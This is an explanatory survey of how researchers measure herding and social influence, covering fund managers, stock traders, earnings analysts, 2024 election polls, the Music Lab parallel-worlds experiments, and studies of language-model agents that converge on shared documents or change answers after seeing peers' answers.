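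Suppose *p*(*t*) is one half and 8 of the 10 managers who trade a stock buy it. The gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The number of heads in ten coin tosses differs from five by 1.23 on average, so *AF* is 0.123 and *H* is 0.30 − 0.123 = 0.177. If 80 of 100 managers buy, the gap is the same but *AF* is only 0.04, so *H* is about 0.26. If ten managers split evenly, *H* is −0.123. When managers decide independently, *H* averages zero.

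Lakonishok and his colleagues applied the measure to 769 American funds, mostly corporate pension plans, between 1985 and 1989 and found an average *H* of 2.7%. Bikhchandani and Sharma report averages from two later studies of mutual funds, 2.5% for 274 funds over the decade to 1984 and 3.4% for virtually all funds between 1975 and 1994. An *H* of 2.5% means that if 100 funds traded a typical stock, two or three more of them would be on the same side than if they had decided independently. The figures were higher for small companies, and Lakonishok and his colleagues suggested that this is because managers pay more attention to each other when there is less public information about a stock.

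These averages don't show that any manager influenced another, because the null model treats every stock as equally attractive. Suppose ten managers trade each stock. Good news about half of the stocks gives each manager a 60% chance of buying them, and bad news about the rest lowers the chance to 40%. Even if the managers decide alone, *H* averages 2.4%, almost exactly the level in the smaller mutual-fund study. Shared strategies also raise *H*. Many mutual funds buy stocks that have recently risen, so they buy the same ones.

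The measure can also miss influence. If managers follow one another into the stock market as a whole, *p*(*t*) rises along with each stock's proportion of buyers, and *H* hardly changes. The measure counts managers but ignores how much each one buys, and it doesn't show whether the same managers stay together from one quarter to the next.

Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that managers usually learn of each other's trades in a single stock soon enough to copy them. They think managers are more likely to imitate each other when choosing an industry or a country, where they can see roughly what others are doing. On this view, the low averages are still surprising, because one would expect professional investors to react more similarly to the same earnings announcements.

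Russ Wermers, who produced the 3.4% figure, also found that the stocks that herds of funds bought earned more over the following six months than those they sold. The funds may therefore have been responding to real information, but the returns don't establish whether each fund found it independently.

### Inferring what traders privately believed

Trading records don't show when a trader acts against her own information, so *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2012) presents a model for inferring it.

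In the model, a stock's value can change only overnight. On days when it has changed, some traders know there has been news and have a private, often poor, signal about whether it is good or bad. The other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. A market maker sets prices without knowing whether there has been news.

Suppose a stock was worth $100 yesterday and is now worth $110 if there was good news, $90 if there was bad news, and still $100 if there was none. After a run of purchases, someone who was sure there had been news might think it 75% likely to be good. An informed trader with a weak bad signal lowers this to 70%, so she values the stock at $104. The market maker also puts the chance that any news was good at 75%, but thinks it only 50% likely that there was news, so he values the stock at $102.50. If we ignore the small gap between buying and selling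 prices, she buys, although she would have sold based on her signal alone. Rising prices would normally prevent this, but here they rise too slowly because the market maker is unsure whether there was any news.

#### Why the order of trades matters

Cipriani and Guarino compared their model with an earlier one by David Easley, Nicholas Kiefer and Maureen O'Hara, in which informed traders are always right. On a day of good news, those traders buy regardless of what anyone else has done. A purchase is therefore as likely late in the day as early on, and the probability of a sequence of trades depends only on the day's totals. Ten purchases followed by ten sales are exactly as likely as the same twenty trades in alternation.

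If signals are often wrong, the order of trades matters too. After a run of purchases, some traders with unfavorable signals buy anyway, which makes another purchase more likely. Cipriani and Guarino therefore calculated the probability of each day's whole sequence, one trade at a time, and looked for the parameter values that made the observed sequences most probable. Those parameters included the accuracy of the signals, and less accurate signals allow more herding.

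They applied this method to Ashland Inc., which was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, using data from 252 trading days in 1995 with about 90 trades a day. They estimated that there was news on 28% of days, that 42% of traders on those days were informed, and that the informed traders' signals were wrong 39% of the time. A likelihood-ratio test firmly rejected the older model's assumption of perfect signals.

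By these estimates, traders with weak enough bad signals would have bought anyway in 30% of trading periods, and those with weak enough good signals would have sold in 37%. Few traders had signals that weak, so on days with news, an average of 2% of informed traders with bad signals would have bought, and 4% of those with good signals would have sold. Herding was concentrated on certain days. On 11% of the days with news, more than 10% of the traders with good signals would have sold. Cipriani and Guarino estimate that herding moved the price by an average of 4% of the stock's expected value.

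Nobody observed these signals, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions. One is that uninformed traders ignore earlier trades. If a pension fund split one large order into twenty small purchases, or uninformed investors bought because the price was rising, purchases would also follow purchases. The model does not represent either case separately, so it could attribute the pattern to informed traders who ignored their signals. Public announcements during the day are less of a problem. Cipriani and Guarino argue that an announcement changes the traders' and the market maker's valuations by the same amount, so the chance of a purchase does not change. This requires the market maker to react as quickly as the traders do.

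### Do forecasters lean toward the consensus?

Analysts who forecast company earnings can see what other analysts have predicted. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) developed a test for herding that compares each analyst's forecast with the consensus at the time and with the earnings the company later reported, rather than measuring how similar the forecasts are to one another.

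Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 per share, and an analyst's best estimate, given everything she knows, including the consensus, is $1.10. If she reports $1.10, the outcome is equally likely to be above or below her forecast. If she moves toward the consensus and reports $1.05, her forecast will usually be too low, even though it is above the consensus. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cents, earnings will exceed her forecast 69% of the time. If she exaggerates her disagreement and reports $1.15, earnings will exceed her forecast only 31% of the time.

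The same reasoning applies in reverse to forecasts below the consensus, and the test averages the two cases:

*S* = ½ × [P(outcome above forecast | forecast above consensus) + P(outcome below forecast | forecast below consensus)]

A score above one half indicates herding, and a score below one half indicates *anti-herding*, a bias away from the consensus.

Taking this average protects the test from common shocks. If an unexpected recession reduces every company's earnings by 5 cents per share, the chance that the outcome is above an honest forecast of $1.10 falls from 50% to 31%, and the chance that it is below an honest forecast of $0.90 rises from 50% to 69%. The average is still 50%. General optimism among analysts cancels out in much the same way. Shared information doesn't produce a false positive either. Ten analysts who read the same report may issue the same forecast, but the test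 does not indicate herding if that forecast is as likely to be too low as too high.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts move too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) applied the same test in Germany and also found anti-herding.

However, an analyst who never looked at the consensus would also get a low score, without deliberately exaggerating, because she would be ignoring useful evidence. If her own estimate and the consensus were equally accurate and had unrelated errors, her forecasts would be too extreme three-quarters of the time, for a score of 0.25. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts give their private information too much weight on average, especially when their forecasts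 are more favorable than the consensus. This could come from overconfidence or a wish to stand out. In cascade experiments, participants with nothing to gain from standing out also often relied too much on their own signals.

Analysts can also influence one another and still produce a score of one half. An analyst might plan to forecast $1.20, then lower this to $1.10 after seeing the consensus. If $1.10 is the best estimate, the test will not detect that others influenced her. "Herding" here means a bias toward the consensus, which is narrower than social influence. People in an information cascade can copy others while making unbiased use of what they know.

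Evidence on analysts' recommendations to buy or sell a stock points the other way. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices react more when an analyst moves away from the consensus than when she moves closer to it. They infer that investors discount recommendations that follow the crowd because they know analysts tend to herd. But a recommendation close to the consensus may contain less news even if the analyst reached it alone. The two kinds of evidence are also compatible, because an analyst might exaggerate in her earnings forecasts but hesitate to be the only one recommending a sale.

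### Polls that agree too closely

Opinion polls should disagree, because each one interviews different people. In a tied race between two candidates, a random sample of 1,000 voters gives either candidate a share with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158

or 1.58 percentage points. Each point one candidate gains is a point the other loses, so the standard deviation of the margin between them is twice as large, at 3.16 points. About 57% of such polls should show a margin of less than 2.5 points, and about 11% should give one candidate a lead of more than 5.

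In 2024, the polling analyst Nate Silver compared swing-state polls from October with this kind of calculation. Given their sample sizes, he expected 55% of them to show Kamala Harris and Donald Trump within 2.5 points of each other if the race was tied. Almost 80% did, as Hot Air (2024) quotes him. Silver put the odds against at least that many close polls at 9.5 trillion to 1 and accused pollsters of herding, according to The Daily Wire's *Nate Silver Explains Why He Is Skeptical Of Battleground State Polling* (2024). Josh Clinton and John Lapinski found a similar pattern in an analysis published by NBC Boston. Only 9 of 321 swing-state polls had a margin above 5 points, but Clinton and Lapinski expected about 32 even if every state was tied.

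Odds of trillions to one rule out the null model, in which polls are independent and differ only through random sampling, but they don't show which of those two assumptions is wrong. A pollster may have adjusted a result to match the others or withheld one that looked odd. But pollsters also *weight* their samples, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the electorate, and this can make independent polls more alike.

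#### Weighting by past vote

Many pollsters in 2024 asked people how they had voted in 2020 and weighted the answers to match that year's result. Suppose the 2020 electorate in a state was evenly split between Biden and Trump, and 95% of each side's voters planned to vote for the same party again. Without weighting, one sample might happen to contain 53% Trump voters and another 47%. Weighting removes this difference, so only the number of people who switch sides can vary. The standard deviation of a candidate's share in a poll of 1,000 falls to

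√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.0069

and that of the margin falls from 3.16 points to 1.38. About 93% of polls would then be within 2.5 points of a tie, more than Silver observed, even if every pollster worked alone. In practice the effect is smaller. Some pollsters did not weight this way, people misremember their votes, and the 2024 electorate included people who had not voted in 2020.

Sam Wang made the same objection on election day in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Herding, or judgment?*, warning that people could mistake reweighting for herding.

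The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of swing-state margins in the final two weeks averaged 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. The task force compared each poll with the average of other polls from the seven days before its release and with the average from the seven days after. Pollsters can only copy results that are already public, so a copied poll should be closer to the earlier average. The task force found no significant difference overall, and only one firm's polls were significantly closer to earlier polls than to later ones.

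This test would miss a lot of copying in a race that stable. If the average barely moves, a copied result is equally close to the polls before and after it. And if later pollsters copy too, their results will also be close to it.

A second check is more convincing. The task force weighted the raw answers from dozens of polls itself, without reference to what any pollster had published. In the polls that recorded respondents' 2020 votes, the errors had a standard deviation of 7.5 points before weighting, 5.2 after the task force weighted by demographics, and 4.8 with the pollsters' own weights. When the task force weighted by both demographics and the 2020 vote, in nearly the same set of polls, the standard deviation was 4.1. Ordinary weighting was therefore enough to produce at least as much agreement as the pollsters had. However, the polls came from firms that chose to share their data,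 and a firm that had been adjusting its results might be less willing to do so.

AAPOR concludes that similar methods, not herding, were the main reason for the narrow spread. That seems the better explanation, but the two are hard to separate completely. A pollster who tries several weighting schemes and publishes the result closest to the polling average is herding, even if each scheme is reasonable on its own. To detect this, an investigator would need to know which schemes the pollster tried, or whether she chose one before seeing the data.

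The polls agreed with one another but shared an error, overstating Democratic margins by an average of 2.7 points. Their average error on the margin was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020, but this was the third presidential election in a row in which polls underestimated Republicans. One reason is that most pollsters expected turnout to resemble that of 2020, but it rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden.

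### Trading agents that read the same documents

Language-model trading agents often look up news and analysis before they trade, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song, 2026, ICLR workshop) tested what happens when agents look up the same documents. Song gave all the agents identical market data and the same cautious risk limits, and varied only the share of retrieved documents they had in common. The agents could not communicate, and they traded in a backtest, a simulation that used historical minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices.

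The average correlation between two agents' actions was 0.04 when the agents shared no retrieved documents and 0.41 when they shared all of them. By the formula used earlier for the effective number of votes, ten agents would behave like about seven independent traders in the first case and about two in the second. The agents' combined positions were also more volatile when they shared documents, but their profits were not consistently higher.

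Song calls this herding. In the terms used here it is common-cause agreement, because no agent learned what another had chosen. The agents also shouldn't have been able to influence each other through prices, the usual indirect route in a market, since historical prices don't respond to simulated trades. An LSV calculation on the agents' trades could still produce a high number, for the same reason it does when fund managers read the same news.

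The experiment is still good evidence about what caused the agreement, because Song controlled which documents the agents read. The correlation of 0.04 also shows that identical price data alone did little to make the agents act alike.

In a market where agents trade with one another, the effects of shared information and mutual influence can combine. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which every agent received eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of an asset's value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times the baseline. The paper attributes this to the commentary, which gave all the agents the same error, so adding more agents did not help. The commentary was the original cause, but if the agents also took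 a falling price as confirmation that the asset was worth less, some of the gap came from their influence on one another. Separating the two effects would require a run in which the agents receive the commentary but see prices that their trades cannot move.

An investigator looking for influence among agents in a real market would need a record of the documents, prices and messages each agent had received before it traded. The investigator would then need to rerun each decision without the information about other traders, and do so many times because agents' choices vary from run to run. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, surveyed research on trading agents and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Of the ten kinds of evidence they looked for, reruns of a decision on identical inputs were the rarest.

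## Experiments that run the same group with and without influence

Researchers can run several copies of a small artificial market, which they can't do with a real market or election. In this *parallel-worlds* design, they randomly divide participants into separate populations and offer all of them the same options. Members of one population choose without seeing anyone else's choices, which provides a no-contact baseline. In each of the other populations, or *worlds*, people see what earlier members of their own world chose, but nothing from any other world.

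Randomly assigning people to worlds removes the main difficulties of working from records. Apart from chance differences, the worlds contain similar people, so homophily can't explain why one world favors an option that another rejects. Common causes can't explain it either. A song that is catchy, or that a radio station starts playing halfway through the experiment, should do better in every world, including the baseline.

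### Music Lab

The best-known experiment of this kind ran on a website called Music Lab. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tried to explain why hit songs are many times more successful than the average song, yet experts routinely fail to predict them. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website popular with American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could play as many songs as they liked, and they rated each song they played from one to five stars before having the option to download it.

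One-fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest equally among eight worlds, where participants also saw how many times earlier members of their world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each influence world and 1,400 in the baseline each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the influence worlds.

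In both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight influence worlds than in the baseline. Which songs succeeded also varied between worlds more than chance would produce. Salganik and colleagues used a song's share of downloads in the baseline to measure its appeal to people who choose alone. The best songs by this measure never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

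Concentration and variation were both greater in the second experiment, which suggests that sorting by popularity strengthened the influence. The evidence for this is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. They recruited from different parts of the same website, and the share of female participants rose from 36% to 74%. Comparisons within each experiment don't have this problem, since each had its own baseline.

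If participants had already known which songs were popular elsewhere, the baseline would have contained social influence. The researchers therefore showed the list of bands and songs to a college radio DJ and a music editor, and neither recognized any of them. Asking participants was less informative, since about 14% said they had heard of a band the researchers had made up.

### Two ways to measure the effect

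Researchers can compare each influence world with the baseline, or compare the influence worlds with one another. A common measure for the first comparison is *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each world, it is the sum over all songs of

(song's share in this world) × ln(song's share in this world / song's share in the baseline)

It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. For the second comparison, Salganik and colleagues defined *unpredictability* as the absolute difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and then over all songs.

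Suppose there are only two songs. In the baseline, song A gets 60% of the downloads and song B gets 40%. A gets 90% in one influence world and 30% in another. The divergences are

World 1: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

World 2: 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) = −0.208 + 0.392 = 0.184

The average divergence is 0.205. Each song's share differs by 60 percentage points between the two worlds, so unpredictability is 0.6.

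If A had instead received 90% in both worlds, the average divergence would be 0.226, slightly higher than before, but unpredictability would be zero. This is because divergence measures any departure from what people choose alone, while unpredictability measures only how much the outcomes differ between worlds.

Both measures are usually above zero even without influence, because two finite samples rarely match exactly. To estimate how much unpredictability chance alone would produce, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the baseline population into two groups, each the size of an influence world, and compared them, repeating this 1,000 times. They had assigned twice as many people to the baseline as to each influence world to allow for this split.

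### Music Lab with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji, Chen and Macy, October 2026) repeated the design with agents. The researchers tested 13 models, including five *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Because the models might have encountered the original songs in training, the researchers generated 48 new ones with the music program Suno. Agents saw only the titles and lyrics.

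Each model had 17 worlds. One was a baseline with 1,440 agents, and the other 16 had 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents across the 13 models. The prompt gave each agent an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres of music. In turn, each agent looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song to others.

In the influence worlds, agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in the same world. In the eight "weak influence" worlds, the titles were in random order. In the eight "strong influence" worlds, the most recommended titles came first, and agents were told this in the prompt.

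#### How far the agents followed one another

All 13 models departed significantly from their own baselines under both weak and strong influence. To compare the models with people, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues calculated the same measures from the original Music Lab data. On average, the models' KL divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

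Unpredictability under strong influence averaged 0.0239, compared with 0.0028 between random halves of the baseline. These numbers are small because they are averages over 48 songs, most of which have small shares. Multiplying by 48 and dividing by two gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to a different song to make two worlds match. That share was about 57% for a typical pair of influence worlds and 7% for the baseline halves.

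Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people on average, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

The baseline also separates agreement caused by influence from agreement that existed without it. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated recommendations are, from 0 when every song has an equal share to nearly 1 when a single song gets everything. Reasoning models averaged 0.53 with no contact and 0.72 under strong influence, while the average for the other models rose from 0.40 to 0.84. The reasoning models therefore agreed more than the others without contact, but influence added less to their agreement. In the human baseline, the coefficient was only 0.19.

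#### The first 30 agents

To test how much a song's popularity depends on the earliest choices, the researchers compared two predictors. One was the song's share in the baseline. The other was its share among the first 30 agents in the same world, which they correlated with its share among all later agents. Agents with the same fixed tastes could produce a high correlation without influencing one another, but then the baseline should predict popularity at least as well.

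| Population | Baseline, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Baseline, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Under weak influence, people's choices followed the baseline much more closely than they followed the first 30 participants. The reverse was true of every model except GPT-5. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, later agents almost exactly reproduced the ranking that the first 30 happened to create. Their choices had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 agents and 0.12 with the baseline.

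#### Capability and settings

More capable models, as ranked by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other skills, herded less. The rank correlation between index score and KL divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. With 13 models, it is hard to tell whether capability itself matters, because reasoning models scored much higher on average (32 compared with 11) and the models also differed in size and training. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks, conversation between agents or rewards for conforming could increase the risk.

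Making the models' answers less random did not reduce herding. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the models without reasoning raised average divergence under strong influence from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four reduced average divergence across all the models from 1.19 to 0.75. An agent that can read only four sets of lyrics cannot tell whether the other 44 songs are better, so popularity affects which songs it considers at all.

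### Do the worlds correct themselves?

An early lead for a mediocre song might not last. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, tested this by splitting the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half. He ranked the songs by their downloads in each half and correlated each ranking with the baseline ranking. The later ranking excludes earlier downloads, so a song can't keep its position just because it once had a lead. If the correlation rises from the earlier half to the later one, people's choices are moving back toward what they would have been without contact.

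The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues calculate that the average rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second. Even people who choose alone don't reproduce the baseline ranking perfectly, so van de Rijt also drew samples of downloads from the baseline. In the later half, these samples had correlations of 0.79 and 0.75 with the full baseline. He concludes that the correction was close to complete, which fits the first experiment better than the second, where the sorted list may have slowed the correction.

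His explanation is that many early participants never played the best songs because they had no useful counts to guide them. Later participants mostly tried songs that were already popular, and these tended to be good. On this account, the worlds corrected themselves partly because people followed one another to songs and then judged the songs for themselves.

Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The meaning of that average depends on the model. GPT-5's final shares under strong influence had a correlation of 0.82 with its baseline, so there was little to correct. For Gemma 3 4B, the correlation was 0.12, so a lack of change would mean that the distortion persisted. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues add that correction might still occur in sequences longer than 720 agents.

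### Are models really more susceptible than people?

The models can be compared fairly with each other, because they all had the same songs, instructions and number of choices, but they are much less comparable with people. People listened to songs and decided whether to download them, while agents read lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. This could matter a good deal, because someone who downloads a song only has to like it, but someone who recommends a song has to guess what others will like, and a count of earlier recommendations is relevant evidence about that. People also chose how many songs to sample, and the typical participant played only one. The researchers say a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out these differences as the explanation.

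A song's position in the list also affects the comparison. Under strong influence, popular songs were at the top, so a person who just tried the first few would appear to be following the crowd. In the baseline, where the order was random, people strongly preferred songs near the top. Most models chose about evenly from the whole list, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini leaned slightly toward the top. Some of the apparent herding among people was therefore probably a response to position, and the true gap between people and models may be larger than the measured gap.

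This argument assumes that agents don't start to favor the top of the list once they see counts. The researchers propose testing this by putting the least popular songs first. A song's position can't explain the results under weak influence, where the order was random for every agent.

Finally, the agents in each world all ran the same model, and a group that mixed several models might behave differently. The researchers also suggest testing AI-assisted peer review, with agents recommending papers instead of songs.

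### Political positions that switch sides

Researchers can also use parallel worlds to test whether a political division could have turned out differently. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, recruited 4,581 Democrats and Republicans for two experiments, one presented as a survey and the other as a game. The survey had ten worlds and 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In two worlds, participants responded without information about others' answers. In the other eight, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had been more likely to agree with it so far and in red if Republicans had.

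Without influence, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. With influence, they often took opposite sides, but which side each party took varied between worlds. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For example, most Democrats in one world supported a statement about students' character while most Republicans opposed it, and the reverse was true in four other worlds. Between any two influence worlds, the party that favored a statement changed 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

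The division among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the division among later participants. The division in the baseline worlds correlated with it at only 0.18. A pollster who saw only one world would have found a clear partisan divide and might have explained it by the parties' different values.

Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few settled opinions, and reminded participants of their party each time they answered. The results show that chance can determine which party adopts a new position, but not that long-standing disagreements began this way.

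### Randomizing the first vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a social news website where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers gave some new comments an artificial up-vote, others an artificial down-vote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments.

In ordinary voting records, a comment with an early up-vote may get more later just because it is good. Here, the researchers chose at random which comments received an artificial vote, so those with and without one were equally good on average. The first person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. The effect appeared for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics,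 information technology or general news.

An artificial vote might also raise ratings without changing anyone's mind, by attracting people who vote up nearly everything. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could examine this because they observed the same users many times. The artificial votes brought in more voters, but there was little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. Groups of users also changed how often they voted up, so he concludes that a change of opinion was at least part of the effect.

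Down-votes led some users to add further down-votes and others to vote the comment up. These reactions canceled out, so the down-votes had no overall effect on long-run ratings. Comparing only the final ratings would not have revealed that the down-votes had influenced people.

### When every world ends the same way

Experiments with parallel worlds can also fail to show influence. In an experiment with 5,068 people, van de Rijt asked seven questions with two options each, such as which of two pieces of art was better. Without information about others' answers, between 31% and 41% of people chose the less popular option. He then showed other participants a false count that gave the less popular option about 93% of the votes, and updated the count as they answered.

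The first 100 of these participants chose the falsely popular option about half the time, so the count clearly affected them. But later participants saw a smaller lead and followed it less, and the other option eventually won on all seven questions. Over the whole experiment, only one question had percentages that differed significantly from those of people who had seen no counts. A researcher who saw only the final totals would have had little reason to suspect any influence.

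*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) explains why some experiments produce different winners in different worlds and others don't, by looking at how people react when an option moves from just behind to just ahead. Suppose 45% of people choose option A when they see a tie, a lead of any size adds 10 percentage points, and being behind subtracts 10. Once A is slightly ahead, 55% choose it and it stays ahead, but if it falls slightly behind, 35% choose it and it stays behind. Some worlds will therefore settle at 55% and others at 35%.

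Now suppose that A is less attractive and only 30% choose it when they see a tie. Even when A is ahead, only 40% choose it, so it soon loses the lead and every world settles at 20%. After enough choices, the worlds will be practically identical, although a third of the people who would have chosen A in a tie now choose the other option because it is ahead. If 30% also choose A when they have no information about others, comparing the influence worlds with the baseline will reveal the change, but comparing them with each other will not.

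In general, the less attractive option can keep a lead if moving from just behind to just ahead raises its support by more than the gap in support between the two options when neither leads. The move adds 20 points in both examples, but the gap is 10 points in the first and 40 in the second.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked this condition against three experiments. The less attractive option won in at least one world on 28 of the 29 questions that met the condition, and on 5 of the 26 that did not. They used the same answers to estimate people's reactions and to identify the winners, so this tests how well the theory explains existing data rather than how well it predicts new results. When they used separate data for the two steps, they found moderate support.

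In the political experiment by Macy and colleagues, one of the three, participants learned only which party was more likely to agree, so the smallest lead looked the same as a large one. On 19 of the 20 statements, the party less inclined to support the statement became its main supporter in at least one world.

Differences between worlds, when they occur, are still stronger evidence of influence than a departure from the baseline. Such a departure might have nothing to do with what others chose, especially among agents, because adding counts also changes the prompt. A model might pick different songs whenever numbers appear beside the titles, whatever the numbers are. But this would affect all its worlds in the same way, so it could not make different songs the favorites in different worlds. If only the comparison with the baseline shows an effect, an experimenter could randomly reassign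 the counts among the songs. Agents that respond to popularity should then favor whichever songs have the highest counts, while agents that respond only to the presence of numbers should make the same choices as before.

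## Testing what peers change in a single agent's answer

Many experiments on language models ask an agent a question, show it its peers' answers, ask again and count the changes. That count can be misleading because the agent might have changed its answer without seeing its peers' answers. To measure this, Hao and colleagues took exam questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without showing it any other copy's answer. The copies changed 37% of their answers.

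The wording of the request also affects how often an agent changes its answer. In a separate test on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. If researchers ask only the agents that see their peers' answers to "reconsider", they will therefore overstate the peers' influence.

### One first answer, three second rounds

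The main experiment used 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. Hao and colleagues had complete data for 1,040 of the 1,048 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, they ran three separate second rounds, all starting from the same first answer. Every prompt repeated the question, gave the agent its earlier answer and asked it to reconsider. One prompt added nothing else, another added the four peers' answers, and the third added both the peers' answers and their reasoning. The agent had no memory of the other second rounds.

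Hao and colleagues then sorted the pairs by comparing the three results with the first answer:

| Category | Alone | With peers' answers | With answers and reasoning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changed | Any result | Any result | 1,923 |
| Strict conformity | Unchanged | Changed to a peer's answer | Any result | 960 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed to a peer's answer | 487 |
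| Stable | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1,687 |
| Other | Unchanged | Any other pattern | Any other pattern | 143 |

Agents changed their answers alone in 1,923 of the 5,200 pairs (36.98%). *Strict conformity* is only possible in the other 3,277, and it occurred in 960 of them (29.3%). A researcher without the solo round would have reported a much larger effect, because agents changed 2,436 answers (47%) when they saw their peers' answers. In 1,342 of those cases, the agent had also changed its answer alone.

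### A single rerun is a noisy control

In the solo round, an agent answers once without its peers, and it might answer differently the next time. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same GPQA questions three times in identical form, two runs disagreed 22.4% of the time.

This noise can look like conformity. Suppose an agent that reconsiders a question keeps answer A 70% of the time and switches to B 30% of the time, whatever its peers say. If it keeps A in the solo round, it still has a 30% chance of switching to B in the round with peers. If any peer had answered B, the sorting rule would count that switch as strict conformity, although the peers had no effect.

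The published counts allow a rough check of whether peers influenced the agents. In 1,094 pairs, the agent kept its answer in the solo round but changed it when it saw its peers' answers. In 581 pairs, the reverse happened. If the peers' answers made no difference, these numbers should be about equal, because the two rounds would be repeats of the same procedure. The excess of 513 pairs, about 10% of the total, is good evidence that peers influenced the agents. But the 581 reverse cases suggest that many of the 960 cases of strict conformity could be noise. Subtracting one number from the other would not give the true number of changes caused by peers, because seeing peers who agreed with them may have stopped some agents from changing. Several solo rounds for each pair would show how often each agent changes its answer by itself.

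Hao and colleagues found stronger evidence of influence in an experiment where they chose the peers' answers. They took 250 questions on which an agent had given a wrong answer and kept it after reconsidering alone. They then varied how many of its four peers gave the correct answer. The agents were right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The agents, questions and first answers were the same each time, so only the peers' answers can explain a difference this large.

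The rates depend heavily on the model. When working alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it saw its peers' answers, so the main effect of seeing them was to make its answers more stable. Even so, Qwen3-Plus gave up about 39% of the answers it had kept when alone for a peer's answer, compared with about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An experimenter who measured only total changes would have missed both effects.

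### Corrections and new errors

Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Results were no better among the 487 agents that switched answers only after reading their peers' reasoning, of which 146 corrected an error and 166 made a new one.

Agents that started out wrong often couldn't learn the right answer from their peers because no peer had it. This was the case for 891 of the 1,811 wrong answers that were stable in the solo round. When at least one peer was right, these agents were more likely to adopt the correct answer (33%) than agents that started out right were to adopt a wrong one (24%), after adjustment for how many peers shared the agent's first answer.

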